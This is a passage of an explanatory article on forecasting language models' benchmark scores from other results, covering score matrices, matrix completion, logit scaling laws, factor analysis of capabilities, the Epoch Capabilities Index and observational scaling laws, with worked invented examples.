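# Predicting language model performance on unseen benchmarks from results on other tasks

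## What is forecast, and from what information

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a language model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare models in areas such as mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and the use of software. Forecasting a benchmark score means estimating what a model would score on a benchmark without running it there. The estimate must use other evidence, such as the model's scores on other tasks, the scores of other models, the amount of computation used in training, or a description of the benchmark's tasks.

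The usual reason for forecasting is to save money and time on evaluation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) point out in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a leading model is now released with scores on 40 or more benchmarks, that its developers ran many of the same tests repeatedly during training, and that a round of evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Forecasts also help a company decide whether to train a larger model, by giving it some idea of what the model will be able to do before it pays for the training.

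### The score matrix

The evidence fits in a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark, and a score wherever someone has tested that model on that benchmark. The example below uses invented models and numbers and adds a column for training compute on the left.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Knowledge | Maths | Web tasks | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
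| Heron-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 46 | 18 | 9 | – |
| Heron-13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 55 | – | 14 | – |
| Heron-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69 | 52 | – | – |
| Kestrel | not published | 74 | – | – | – |

The three Herons are a model family, meaning that one developer built them by the same recipe at several sizes, as Meta did with Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. The number in each name is the model's count of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in billions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the standard approximation of 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The compute column assumes 2 trillion tokens for each Heron. Kestrel comes from another company, which has published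 nothing about how the model was trained.

Real score matrices are far larger, and a larger share of their cells is empty. The one Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and only 23.3% of its cells contain a score.

### Four forecasting situations

A forecast estimates a target model's missing score on a target benchmark. Its difficulty depends mostly on where that score belongs in the matrix.

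Heron-13B has no maths score, but it has scores on two other benchmarks, and a smaller and a larger Heron have both taken the maths test. Both sets of scores help predict the missing one, which very likely lies between 18 and 52. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied missing scores like this one in the records of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks. A typical problem was to predict how well a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 would do at elementary maths from the results of other GPT-3 sizes on other tasks and of other model families on elementary maths.

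**A new model with a few scores.** Kestrel has only one score, 74 on Knowledge. That is a little above Heron-70B's score, so a reasonable first guess puts Kestrel's maths score a little above 52. The guess could be badly wrong if Kestrel's developer trained it on a lot of factual text and very little mathematics, and only a score on another benchmark would reveal this. Ye and colleagues call the practical version a "sneak peek", in which a new model family is run on some of the tasks and its scores on the others are predicted. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests this situation by providing between 1 and 15 of a new model's scores and predicting the rest. Matrix completion means estimating the empty cells of a matrix from the filled ones.

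**A benchmark with scores from other models.** Two Heron models have scores on Web tasks, and the forecaster wants to predict the score of Heron-70B, which is stronger than both. The forecaster chooses a measure of strength that is available for every model involved, such as training compute or performance on other benchmarks. They then fit a curve to the known Web scores against that measure and read off the value for Heron-70B. This is riskier than filling an interior gap, because the answer probably lies outside the range of scores in the Web column. If the measure is training compute, however, the forecast requires no scores from the target model and can be made before it exists.

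**An unscored benchmark.** Nobody has run any model on Contract law. No amount of cleverness with the other columns will fill this one, and the reason is easy to see in the simplest kind of matrix, which Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, use to make the point. Suppose every score is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark:

$$M_{ij} = x_i\,y_j$$

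The Contract law number, $y_4$, appears only in the Contract law column. With that column empty, any value of $y_4$ fits the observed scores perfectly, whether it makes the Contract law scores equal to the Knowledge scores or a tenth as large. Candès and Recht conclude that recovering a matrix requires at least one observation in every row and every column. In this idealised case, a single Contract law score would determine the rest. If Kestrel scored 37, half its Knowledge score, then every other model would also score half its Knowledge score, and Heron-7B would score 23.

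If no model has a score on the benchmark, the information linking it to other tasks has to come from outside the score matrix. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave language models a written description of a benchmark, with its name removed, and asked them to predict the result. Another option is a demand profile, which rates how much of each ability the tasks require. Similarly, a model without any scores has to be linked to other models through its compute or its family.

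### The no-label condition

In all four situations, the forecaster uses no graded answers from the target model on the target benchmark, not even a small sample. The forecaster may use other models' scores on that benchmark and the target model's scores on other benchmarks.

*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) also did without graded answers, but it ran the language model on the ungraded test questions and trained a small second model to estimate accuracy from the language model's confidence scores. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also start from a model's outputs on the target questions. All three methods therefore need the target questions and a run of the model on them, while forecasts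 from other scores need neither.

### Why forecasts can work, and why they can fail

Forecasting works at all because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns of scores, $a$ and $b$, move together across the models that have both:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{a_i-\bar a}{d_a}\right)\left(\frac{b_i-\bar b}{d_b}\right)$$

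Here $n$ is the number of those models, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the column averages, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the standard deviations, each the square root of the mean squared distance of a column's scores from their average. The result is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and about 0 when there is no linear relation. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores, which makes sense when scores are near the maximum on one benchmark but not on the other.

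Models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 in its own collection of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Because the drop between categories is small, a forecaster can learn a fair amount about a model's coding performance from its maths score.

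These figures need some care because a correlation may rest on as few as five models, the minimum Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have in common. (With only two models in common, as for Knowledge and Web tasks in the invented matrix, the correlation is exactly 1 or −1 whenever the scores differ, so it is uninformative.) The correlation also comes out high if a benchmark's results run from a 2019 model to a 2025 one, because almost any other test will put those models in the same order. Agreement can be much weaker among models released within a few months of each other, which are often the ones people want to distinguish.

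A correlation between benchmark scores describes the models and tasks already in the matrix, and several different causes could produce it. Greg Burnham describes two in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One possibility is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. The other is that the skills are separate, and developers raise them all at once because customers want them all. Burnham notes that existing benchmark scores look roughly the same either way. However, the two explanations lead to different forecasts for an unfamiliar task. A single ability should carry over to it, whereas separate skills give no reason to expect a good score on a task that no developer has worked on.

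Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments covered new combinations of models and tasks, and that every model family and task in the test data had already appeared in the data used for fitting. Successful predictions in those experiments therefore do not settle whether performance on an unseen benchmark can be predicted.

### Training compute and the logit

The oldest way of forecasting a model's performance uses no other benchmarks. A compute scaling law is a smooth relation between training compute and error within one model family. Ruan and colleagues write the ordinary version as

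$$\log(E_m) \approx \beta_f \log(C_m) + \alpha_f$$

where $E_m$ is the error of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and the slope $\beta_f$ and intercept $\alpha_f$ belong to the family $f$. The slope is negative, because error falls as compute grows, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor.

The formula suits measures of error that have no upper limit. Benchmark scores are awkward because they have a floor and a ceiling. A model that scores 2% has little room to get worse, one that scores 98% has little room to get better, and in between the score can climb quickly. The logit straightens this S-shaped curve. For a score $s$ written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

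$$\text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

with the natural logarithm. A score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20 and a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.60, so those nine points near the ceiling take up 2.4 units. The nine points from 0.50 to 0.59 take up less than 0.4. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, reverses the step and turns 2.20 back into 0.90. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite logit, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos move such scores slightly inwards before applying the transform.

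For benchmarks, the scaling law replaces the logarithm of the error with its logit. Since error is $1-s$, its logit is the logit of the score with the sign reversed, so fitting a rising line to the logits of the scores is equivalent. For the Herons on Web tasks, the scores 0.09 and 0.14 have logits of −2.31 and −1.82. Compute grows by a factor of 1.86 between those two models, and the logit rises by 0.50. From Heron-13B to Heron-70B, compute grows by a factor of 5.4, which at the same slope adds another 1.36 and brings the logit to −0.46. The logistic function converts that to a forecast of 39%. A straight line through the same two scores, untransformed, would have given 28%, which is 11 points lower.

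A line always fits two points perfectly, so this example can't test whether the relationship is linear. Real cases are only a little better. Ruan and colleagues observe that such fits often rest on three to five models and hold only for the recipe behind that model family, so Kestrel's developer may get much better or much worse performance from the same compute. They propose an observational scaling law, which replaces compute with capability factors. These are numbers estimated from a model's scores that help explain its results on many benchmarks at once.

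### Checking a forecast against hidden scores

Researchers test a method by hiding some of the scores they already have, fitting the method on the rest, and comparing its forecasts with the hidden, or held-out, scores. What they hide should match the situation they care about, and hiding scores at random makes the test easiest. When Ye and colleagues did this, their best predictor accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the hidden results, but the fitting data often contained near-duplicates of a hidden result, with the same model and task but one more or one fewer worked example in the prompt.

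Median absolute error is the middle value of the gaps between forecast and actual scores, in score points. If five forecasts miss by 1, 2, 3, 5 and 30 points, the median is 3 and the average is 8.2. The median describes a typical forecast well but doesn't reflect the 30-point miss. It also depends on which scores are included. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method on 27 newly released models and report a median error of 9.20 points with one known score per model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But they count the known scores as forecasts with zero error, so part of the improvement comes from adding zeros rather than from better forecasts.

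R-squared compares a method's errors with those of a very lazy rival, which predicts the average score every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

The actual scores are $y_i$, the forecasts are $\hat y_i$, and the average actual score is $\bar y$. R-squared is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts only as accurate as always predicting the average, and negative for less accurate ones. If three models score 20, 40 and 60 and the forecasts are 25, 40 and 50, R-squared is 0.84. If the models had instead scored 55, 60 and 65 and the forecasts had missed by the same amounts in the same directions, R-squared would be −1.5. The median absolute error is 5 points in both cases. A reader who sees only one of the two measures also needs to know how widely the actual scores were spread.

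### Which method for which situation

| Situation | Example | What ties the target to known data | Suitable kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing cell | Heron-13B on Maths | Scores in the same row and column | Matrix completion, or regression on correlated benchmarks |
| New model with a few scores | Kestrel on Maths | Its few scores, and correlations among earlier models | Matrix completion |
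| Benchmark that other models have taken | Heron-70B on Web tasks | Training compute or capability factors | Compute scaling law within a family; observational scaling law across families |
| Unscored benchmark | Any model on Contract law | A description of the tasks | Forecast by a language model from the description; demand profile |

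## Building the score matrix and finding how many factors explain it

Faults in the score matrix carry over into every forecast made from it. Forecasting also depends on the matrix having a low rank, meaning that a few independent capability factors reproduce most of the scores. If two factors are enough, a few results will predict a new model's other scores fairly well, but if it takes twenty, a maths score will be little help in predicting most of the others. Researchers have found between one and eight factors in different matrices, and much of the disagreement comes from which scores they collected and how they counted the factors.

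### Collecting and filtering the scores

In May 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their matrix from public documents. They started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and copied the scores from each developer's release post and technical documents. These documents usually compare the new model with several competitors, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos added the competitors to the list and searched their documents too, until they found no new models. Leaderboards (public rankings of models) filled some of the remaining gaps. At this stage the matrix had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) contained a score.

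When a cell had several candidate scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the one from the source highest on a fixed list: the release post, then the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), the technical report, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, and finally the leaderboards. In one record they print, GPT-5.2 has 100% on the AIME 2025 maths competition in the release post and 99% in a model card, so the matrix uses 100%. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it selects the developer's number whenever an independent leaderboard disagrees with it.

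Next they removed near-duplicates. The same model often appears at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort (how much work it does before answering), so they kept one setting per model, usually the one its developer emphasised. They also kept one column per benchmark family, where a score from another version of the benchmark could fill a gap if it used the same scale. This left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores.

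Near-duplicates make forecasting look easier than it is, as they did in the BIG-bench experiments by Ye and colleagues. If a hypothetical model, Kestrel, had one row at medium effort with a maths score of 50 and another at high effort with a score of 53, a method could predict a hidden 53 to within three points by copying the 50. Someone with a new model has no near-duplicate row to copy from. Duplicate columns also lower the apparent rank, because two versions of one test rise and fall together regardless of the abilities behind them.

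Some overlapping columns remained after the cleaning. The final list of benchmarks has three columns for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions: the full test, its text-only part, and a version in which models may use tools. It also has two LongFact columns, which both measure the rate of false statements in long answers and have a correlation of 0.997. Scores in columns like these are easier to predict than scores on a new benchmark would be.

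As the last step, Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. Dropping a benchmark can push a model below 15, and dropping that model can push another benchmark below 8, so they repeated the filter until nothing changed. The resulting matrix has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of its cells.

These thresholds are a compromise. Requiring 16 scores per benchmark instead of 8 would have shrunk the matrix to 53 models and 53 benchmarks, with 47.6% of its cells filled. Adding a minimum of 20 scores per model would have left nothing. Stricter filters also tend to make forecasts look more accurate, partly because they remove the models and benchmarks with few scores, whose results are hardest to predict. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which filter was used. Median absolute error was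 4.92 points with no such filter, 4.63 with the chosen one and 3.83 with the 53-by-53 matrix.

By late August 2026, the raw collection had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks, and the same thresholds left a matrix of 129 models and 253 benchmarks. Only 15.0% of the cells in that matrix have a score, because people release new benchmarks faster than they run older models on them.

### What still distorts the matrix

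Developers reported many of the scores in the matrix for their own models. The paper is inconsistent about the share, stating in its text that roughly half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, but in a figure caption that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. Developers may choose favourable settings or leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly. If they do, a method that learns from the published scores will tend to overestimate the missing ones. Epoch AI acknowledges the same risk in its own collection, and adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

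Scores also depend on the evaluation harness, the software that gives the model questions and grades its answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points, and that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points. No method can reliably predict a score more precisely than the test measures it. Harness differences can also be mistaken for differences in ability. If one developer uses a better harness for coding tests than its rivals, its models will look specialised in coding.

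Well-known models have scores on well-known benchmarks, while small models and specialised benchmarks have few scores. The known cells are therefore not a random sample, so the usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion, which assume one, don't apply here. Hiding known scores at random doesn't fully solve the problem, because every hidden score is one that somebody thought worth measuring and publishing.

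### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many columns of scores with a few weighted sums that preserve as much as possible of the variation between models. It works as follows:

1. Subtract each benchmark's average from its column and, usually, divide by the column's standard deviation. A value of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average model.
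2. Give each benchmark a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible across models. This sum is the first component.
3. Find a second set of weights in the same way, with the condition that the new component has no correlation with the first. Continue for as many components as needed.
4. Divide the variance of each component (the square of its standard deviation) by the total variance of all the columns. This gives the share of variance that the component explains.

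With two benchmarks that have a positive correlation $r$, the first component is the sum of the two standardised scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the second is their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A model with standardised scores of 1.2 on Knowledge and 0.8 on Maths gets 1.41 on the first component and 0.28 on the second. The first component alone would put the model at 1.0 on both benchmarks, an error of 0.2 on each. The components explain $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$ of the variance, or 86.5% and 13.5% when $r$ is 0.73.

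A similar formula gives a minimum for any number of benchmarks. If $B$ benchmarks have an average correlation of $\bar r$, equal weights already produce a component with the following share, and the best weights can only do better:

$$\text{share of first component} \ \ge\ \frac{1+(B-1)\,\bar r}{B}$$

If twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.73, their first component must explain at least 75% of the variance. A large first component is another way of describing high correlations, so it isn't extra evidence about why they are high.

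PCA also needs a full table, so researchers have to fill any gaps first. This hardly matters for Ruan and colleagues, who were missing less than 1% of their scores. But when 77% of the matrix is missing, the components partly reflect the method used to fill the empty cells.

### Factor analysis and rotation

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. Each standardised score $z_b$ on benchmark $b$ is a mixture of $K$ shared factors plus a remainder that belongs to that benchmark alone:

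$$z_b = \lambda_{b1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{bK} f_K + e_b$$

The loading $\lambda_{b1}$ measures how strongly benchmark $b$ depends on factor 1. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The factor explains 81% of the first benchmark's variance (0.9 squared), and the other 19% is unique to that benchmark. PCA does not separate shared variance from unique variance, so one erratic benchmark can dominate a principal component, whereas factor analysis would treat most of that benchmark's variation as unique.

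*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis. The table of correlations between benchmarks has a 1 in every diagonal cell because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. The method replaces each of these 1s with an estimate of the variance that the benchmark shares with the others. It then extracts the factors, uses their loadings to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

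The loadings are not unique. Rotating the factors, like turning the axes of a graph without moving the points, gives new loadings that fit the correlations exactly as well. Suppose half of the benchmarks load 0.8 on one factor and 0.3 on another, while the rest load 0.8 and −0.3. The first factor explains 64% of the variance and the second 9%, which looks like one general ability and a minor extra. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about 0.78 and 0.35 for one half and 0.35 and 0.78 for the other. Each factor now explains 36.5% of the variance, but the total is still 73% and every forecast from the two factors is the same.

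Analysts usually prefer rotated factors because each one relates mainly to one group of tasks and is easier to name. Rotating the factors doesn't help determine whether models have one ability or two.

### How many factors researchers have found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of standardised language model tests. They chose three factors with a procedure that balances fit against simplicity. Reading comprehension tasks loaded mainly on the first factor, reasoning tasks on another, and tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text on the third, which they named language modelling. The three factors explained 82% of the variance, in shares of 33%, 31% and 17%. The fit was poor by the usual statistical measures, as they expected with only 29 models, and they repeated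 the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples.

According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a single dominant factor that explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac called this factor *g*, after the general factor in human intelligence tests.

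The two findings differ less than they seem to. The 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues used had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above, their first principal component would explain at least 57% of the variance. Rotation divided that common variation among the three factors and left them correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning. One large general factor and smaller ones would describe the same data about as well.

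Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to 77 base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They used eight benchmarks. The first component was close to an average of all eight and explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Three components out of a possible eight is a less drastic simplification than 97% suggests. Only one of the eight benchmarks tested programming, so the third component rests largely on a single column. (The observational scaling law uses these components as its measure of a model's strength.)

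Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in a matrix of scores for 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks. The factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The researchers ran the tests themselves, with three prompts per task, which avoids many of the problems of published scores. A language model graded the 19 tasks that required longer answers.

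The higher count comes partly from the rule they used. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which explain more variance than one average task does, and they also aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. With 44 tasks, a factor passes the first test if it explains just 2.3% of the variance. Even a table of random numbers has components that pass, because the eigenvalues of a correlation table always average 1. Some of the eight factors are weak. The strongest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task.

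The eight-factor solution held up when Maimon and colleagues changed the data. All eight factors reappeared after they removed 30% of the models at random, and leaving out any one task made little difference. They also argue that factor analysis gives more useful results than PCA. On 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The PCA version had a correlation of 0.28. However, a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86, so these results don't support using factors to predict people's preferences.

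Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors by how accurately it predicts missing scores, which is the most relevant standard here. They hid some of the scores and completed the matrix with one factor, then two, then more. Two factors predicted the hidden scores with the lowest error. To check that the predictions didn't rely on close relatives of the target model, they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one's remaining scores individually, using older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors were still best with logits, but with raw scores, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

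They also looked for blocks of the matrix with no empty cells and applied PCA to those:

| Benchmarks in the block | Models in the block | Variance explained by one component | By two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are less impressive than they appear. Subtracting the averages leaves a block of six models with at most five components, and two of them would explain 40% of the variance even if all five were the same size. A complete block also contains only the benchmarks that everybody reports, which are unlikely to include an unusual one.

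The test with hidden scores is better evidence, but it shows how many factors the data can support, which may be fewer than exist. Each extra factor requires 217 more estimates, one for each model and one for each benchmark, from only 2,604 scores. Adding a factor for a real but narrow ability could therefore easily introduce more error than it removes.

The first of the two factors is general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and it ranks models in nearly the same order as their average standardised scores. The second has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. It doesn't follow overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet both rank above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that it may partly reflect how much each model was trained on each kind of task. The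 factors come from the completed matrix, in which most scores are estimates.

| Study | Models × benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Factor analysis, rotated | Three factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Factor analysis | One dominant factor, 85% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 × 8 | PCA | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
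| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Factor analysis, rotated | Eight factors |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 × 133 | Error on hidden scores; PCA of complete blocks | Two factors |

### The one-factor model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, takes the idea of a single dominant factor to its limit and gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

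$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model with a capability of 2 on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 1 gets $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If its capability were 1, equal to the difficulty, it would get 50%. With a capability of 2 and a slope of 2, it would get 88%, because a steeper slope means the same advantage in capability raises the score further above 50%.

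The logit of model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is $\alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$, which is linear in the model's capability $C_m$. This is factor analysis with one factor on the logit scale, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is the loading. A few known scores are enough to estimate a new model's capability, and the formula then predicts its score on every benchmark whose slope and difficulty $D_b$ are known.

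Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing values that made the squared errors small. The scale is arbitrary because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same amount, or if they are all halved and the slopes doubled. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Epoch AI publishes the index on a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rates only models with at least four benchmark scores.

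A single number per model explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. The average R-squared between fitted and actual scores was 0.71 among benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 among those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so forecasts of hidden ones would probably be somewhat worse. The newest benchmarks are often the ones people most want to forecast, but Ho and colleagues warn that the estimated difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

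The remaining errors follow a pattern, and Ho and colleagues point to two benchmarks with especially clear misfits. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic, which makes Claude, concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

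Greg Burnham found a similar pattern when he applied PCA to the data behind Epoch AI's index. He used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from similar results. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half of the variance. He compared the other components with those from random tables of the same shape, and only the second stood out, barely. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

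Burnham called this component "Claudiness". It is on the edge of statistical significance, but other evidence supports it. Four of the five models at one end of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor are also Claude models, and competition mathematics is at the other end. The two matrices share some sources, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

The pattern has lasted. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models do better at software engineering than their general index suggests. Claude models have done worse at mathematics than that index suggests, but the gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

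### Do few factors mean few abilities?

Benchmark scores can be highly correlated without any shared ability if the matrix includes both very weak and very strong models. High correlations alone therefore don't show that language models have only one or two underlying abilities.

Imagine two unrelated skills that developers improve separately. A model's score on each test is the typical level for models of its date and budget, plus a deviation of its own, and its deviations on the two tests are independent. If the typical level has a standard deviation of $G$ across the matrix and the deviations have a standard deviation of $d$, the correlation between the tests is

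$$r = \frac{G^2}{G^2 + d^2}$$

Suppose $d$ is 5 points. In a matrix spanning old, small models to new, large ones, $G$ might be 15 points, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Among models released in the same season, $G$ might be 2.5 points, and the correlation drops to 0.20. With ten such skills, the first component would explain 91% of the variance in the first matrix and 28% in the second, even though the skills are equally unrelated in both.

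Epoch AI is similarly cautious about its own correlations. It thinks sparse results spread over several years help explain some of the high correlations for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, and current models do differ on these tests.

The factor studies include models of very different sizes. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, models range from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters, and all three factors rise with size, correlating with its logarithm at between 0.49 and 0.70. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for model size. When he fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, the dominant factor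 disappeared. His model also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an observational scaling law did. This suggests that separating size from ability can help with forecasting as well as interpretation.

Even if the first factor reflects model size, it could still measure something general, provided that larger models get better at dozens of tasks nobody prepared them for. Burnham recalls that early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. This may happen less now that developers spend heavily on training data for particular kinds of work. He regards the Claude component as slight evidence that it does, since Anthropic's investment in coding didn't make its models outstanding at advanced mathematics.

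The number of factors also depends on what goes into the matrix. Ruan and colleagues say that this type of analysis "depends heavily" on the choice of models and benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM includes several tests of text prediction, and a matrix without such tests could not reveal one. The programming component that Ruan and colleagues found is partly due to the inclusion of CodeLlama and StarCoder, two model families trained specially on code. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating what tasks demand of a model, treats the disagreement between one factor and three as a sign that the field has not yet met the conditions for this kind of analysis. One of those conditions is a set of tests broad enough to cover all the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for humans.

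A two-factor matrix can still produce good forecasts for models and tasks like those already in it. Correlations that come from a common history of investment are as useful for prediction as any others, as long as the pattern of investment continues.

### What a small factor can hide

A factor that explains little of the total variance can still matter a lot for an individual forecast. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and the main factors explain 90% of the variance. The remaining 10% has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 6 points, which is often more than the gap between the leading models. If the factors explain only half of the variance, as Burnham's first component does, the remainder has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

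Those figures are averages, and the remainder may be concentrated in a few models or benchmarks. The Claude component is small across the whole dataset because most of the models aren't Claude models. But it could be the most important correction when forecasting how the next Claude model will do at software engineering.

An ability that few benchmarks test will look unimportant even if models differ greatly in it. If three of 133 equally weighted benchmarks measured an ability unrelated to everything else, that ability could explain at most 2.3% of the total variance. If only one benchmark measured it, factor analysis could not tell it from noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix has one column labelled as a safety benchmark. When they looked for the best single predictor of each column, the best for this one was a coding test, and their correlation of 0.62 was the lowest for any column.

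## Forecasting a stronger model's score with observational scaling laws

An observational scaling law measures a model's strength by its capability factors instead of its training compute, so researchers can fit the curve to models from every family, including models whose compute is undisclosed. Ruan and colleagues proposed the method in May 2024. In most of their tests, they fitted the curve only to weak models, then forecast the scores of much stronger ones.

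### Fitting the curve

The method needs two sets of scores. The first comes from probe benchmarks, which a forecaster runs on the target model in order to forecast its other scores. Ruan and colleagues used eight probes, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning). The second set consists of other models' scores on the target benchmark. The forecast then takes four steps:

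1. Divide the models that have both kinds of score into a weaker group and a stronger group.
2. Apply PCA to the weaker group's probe scores and keep the first three components. A model's values on these components form its capability vector $S$.
3. Fit a logistic curve that relates $S$ to the weaker models' results on the target benchmark.
4. Calculate $S$ for a stronger model from its probe scores, using the averages and weights from step 2, and read its forecast off the curve.

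The curve in step 3 predicts the error $E_m$, which is the share of the target benchmark that model $m$ gets wrong:

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

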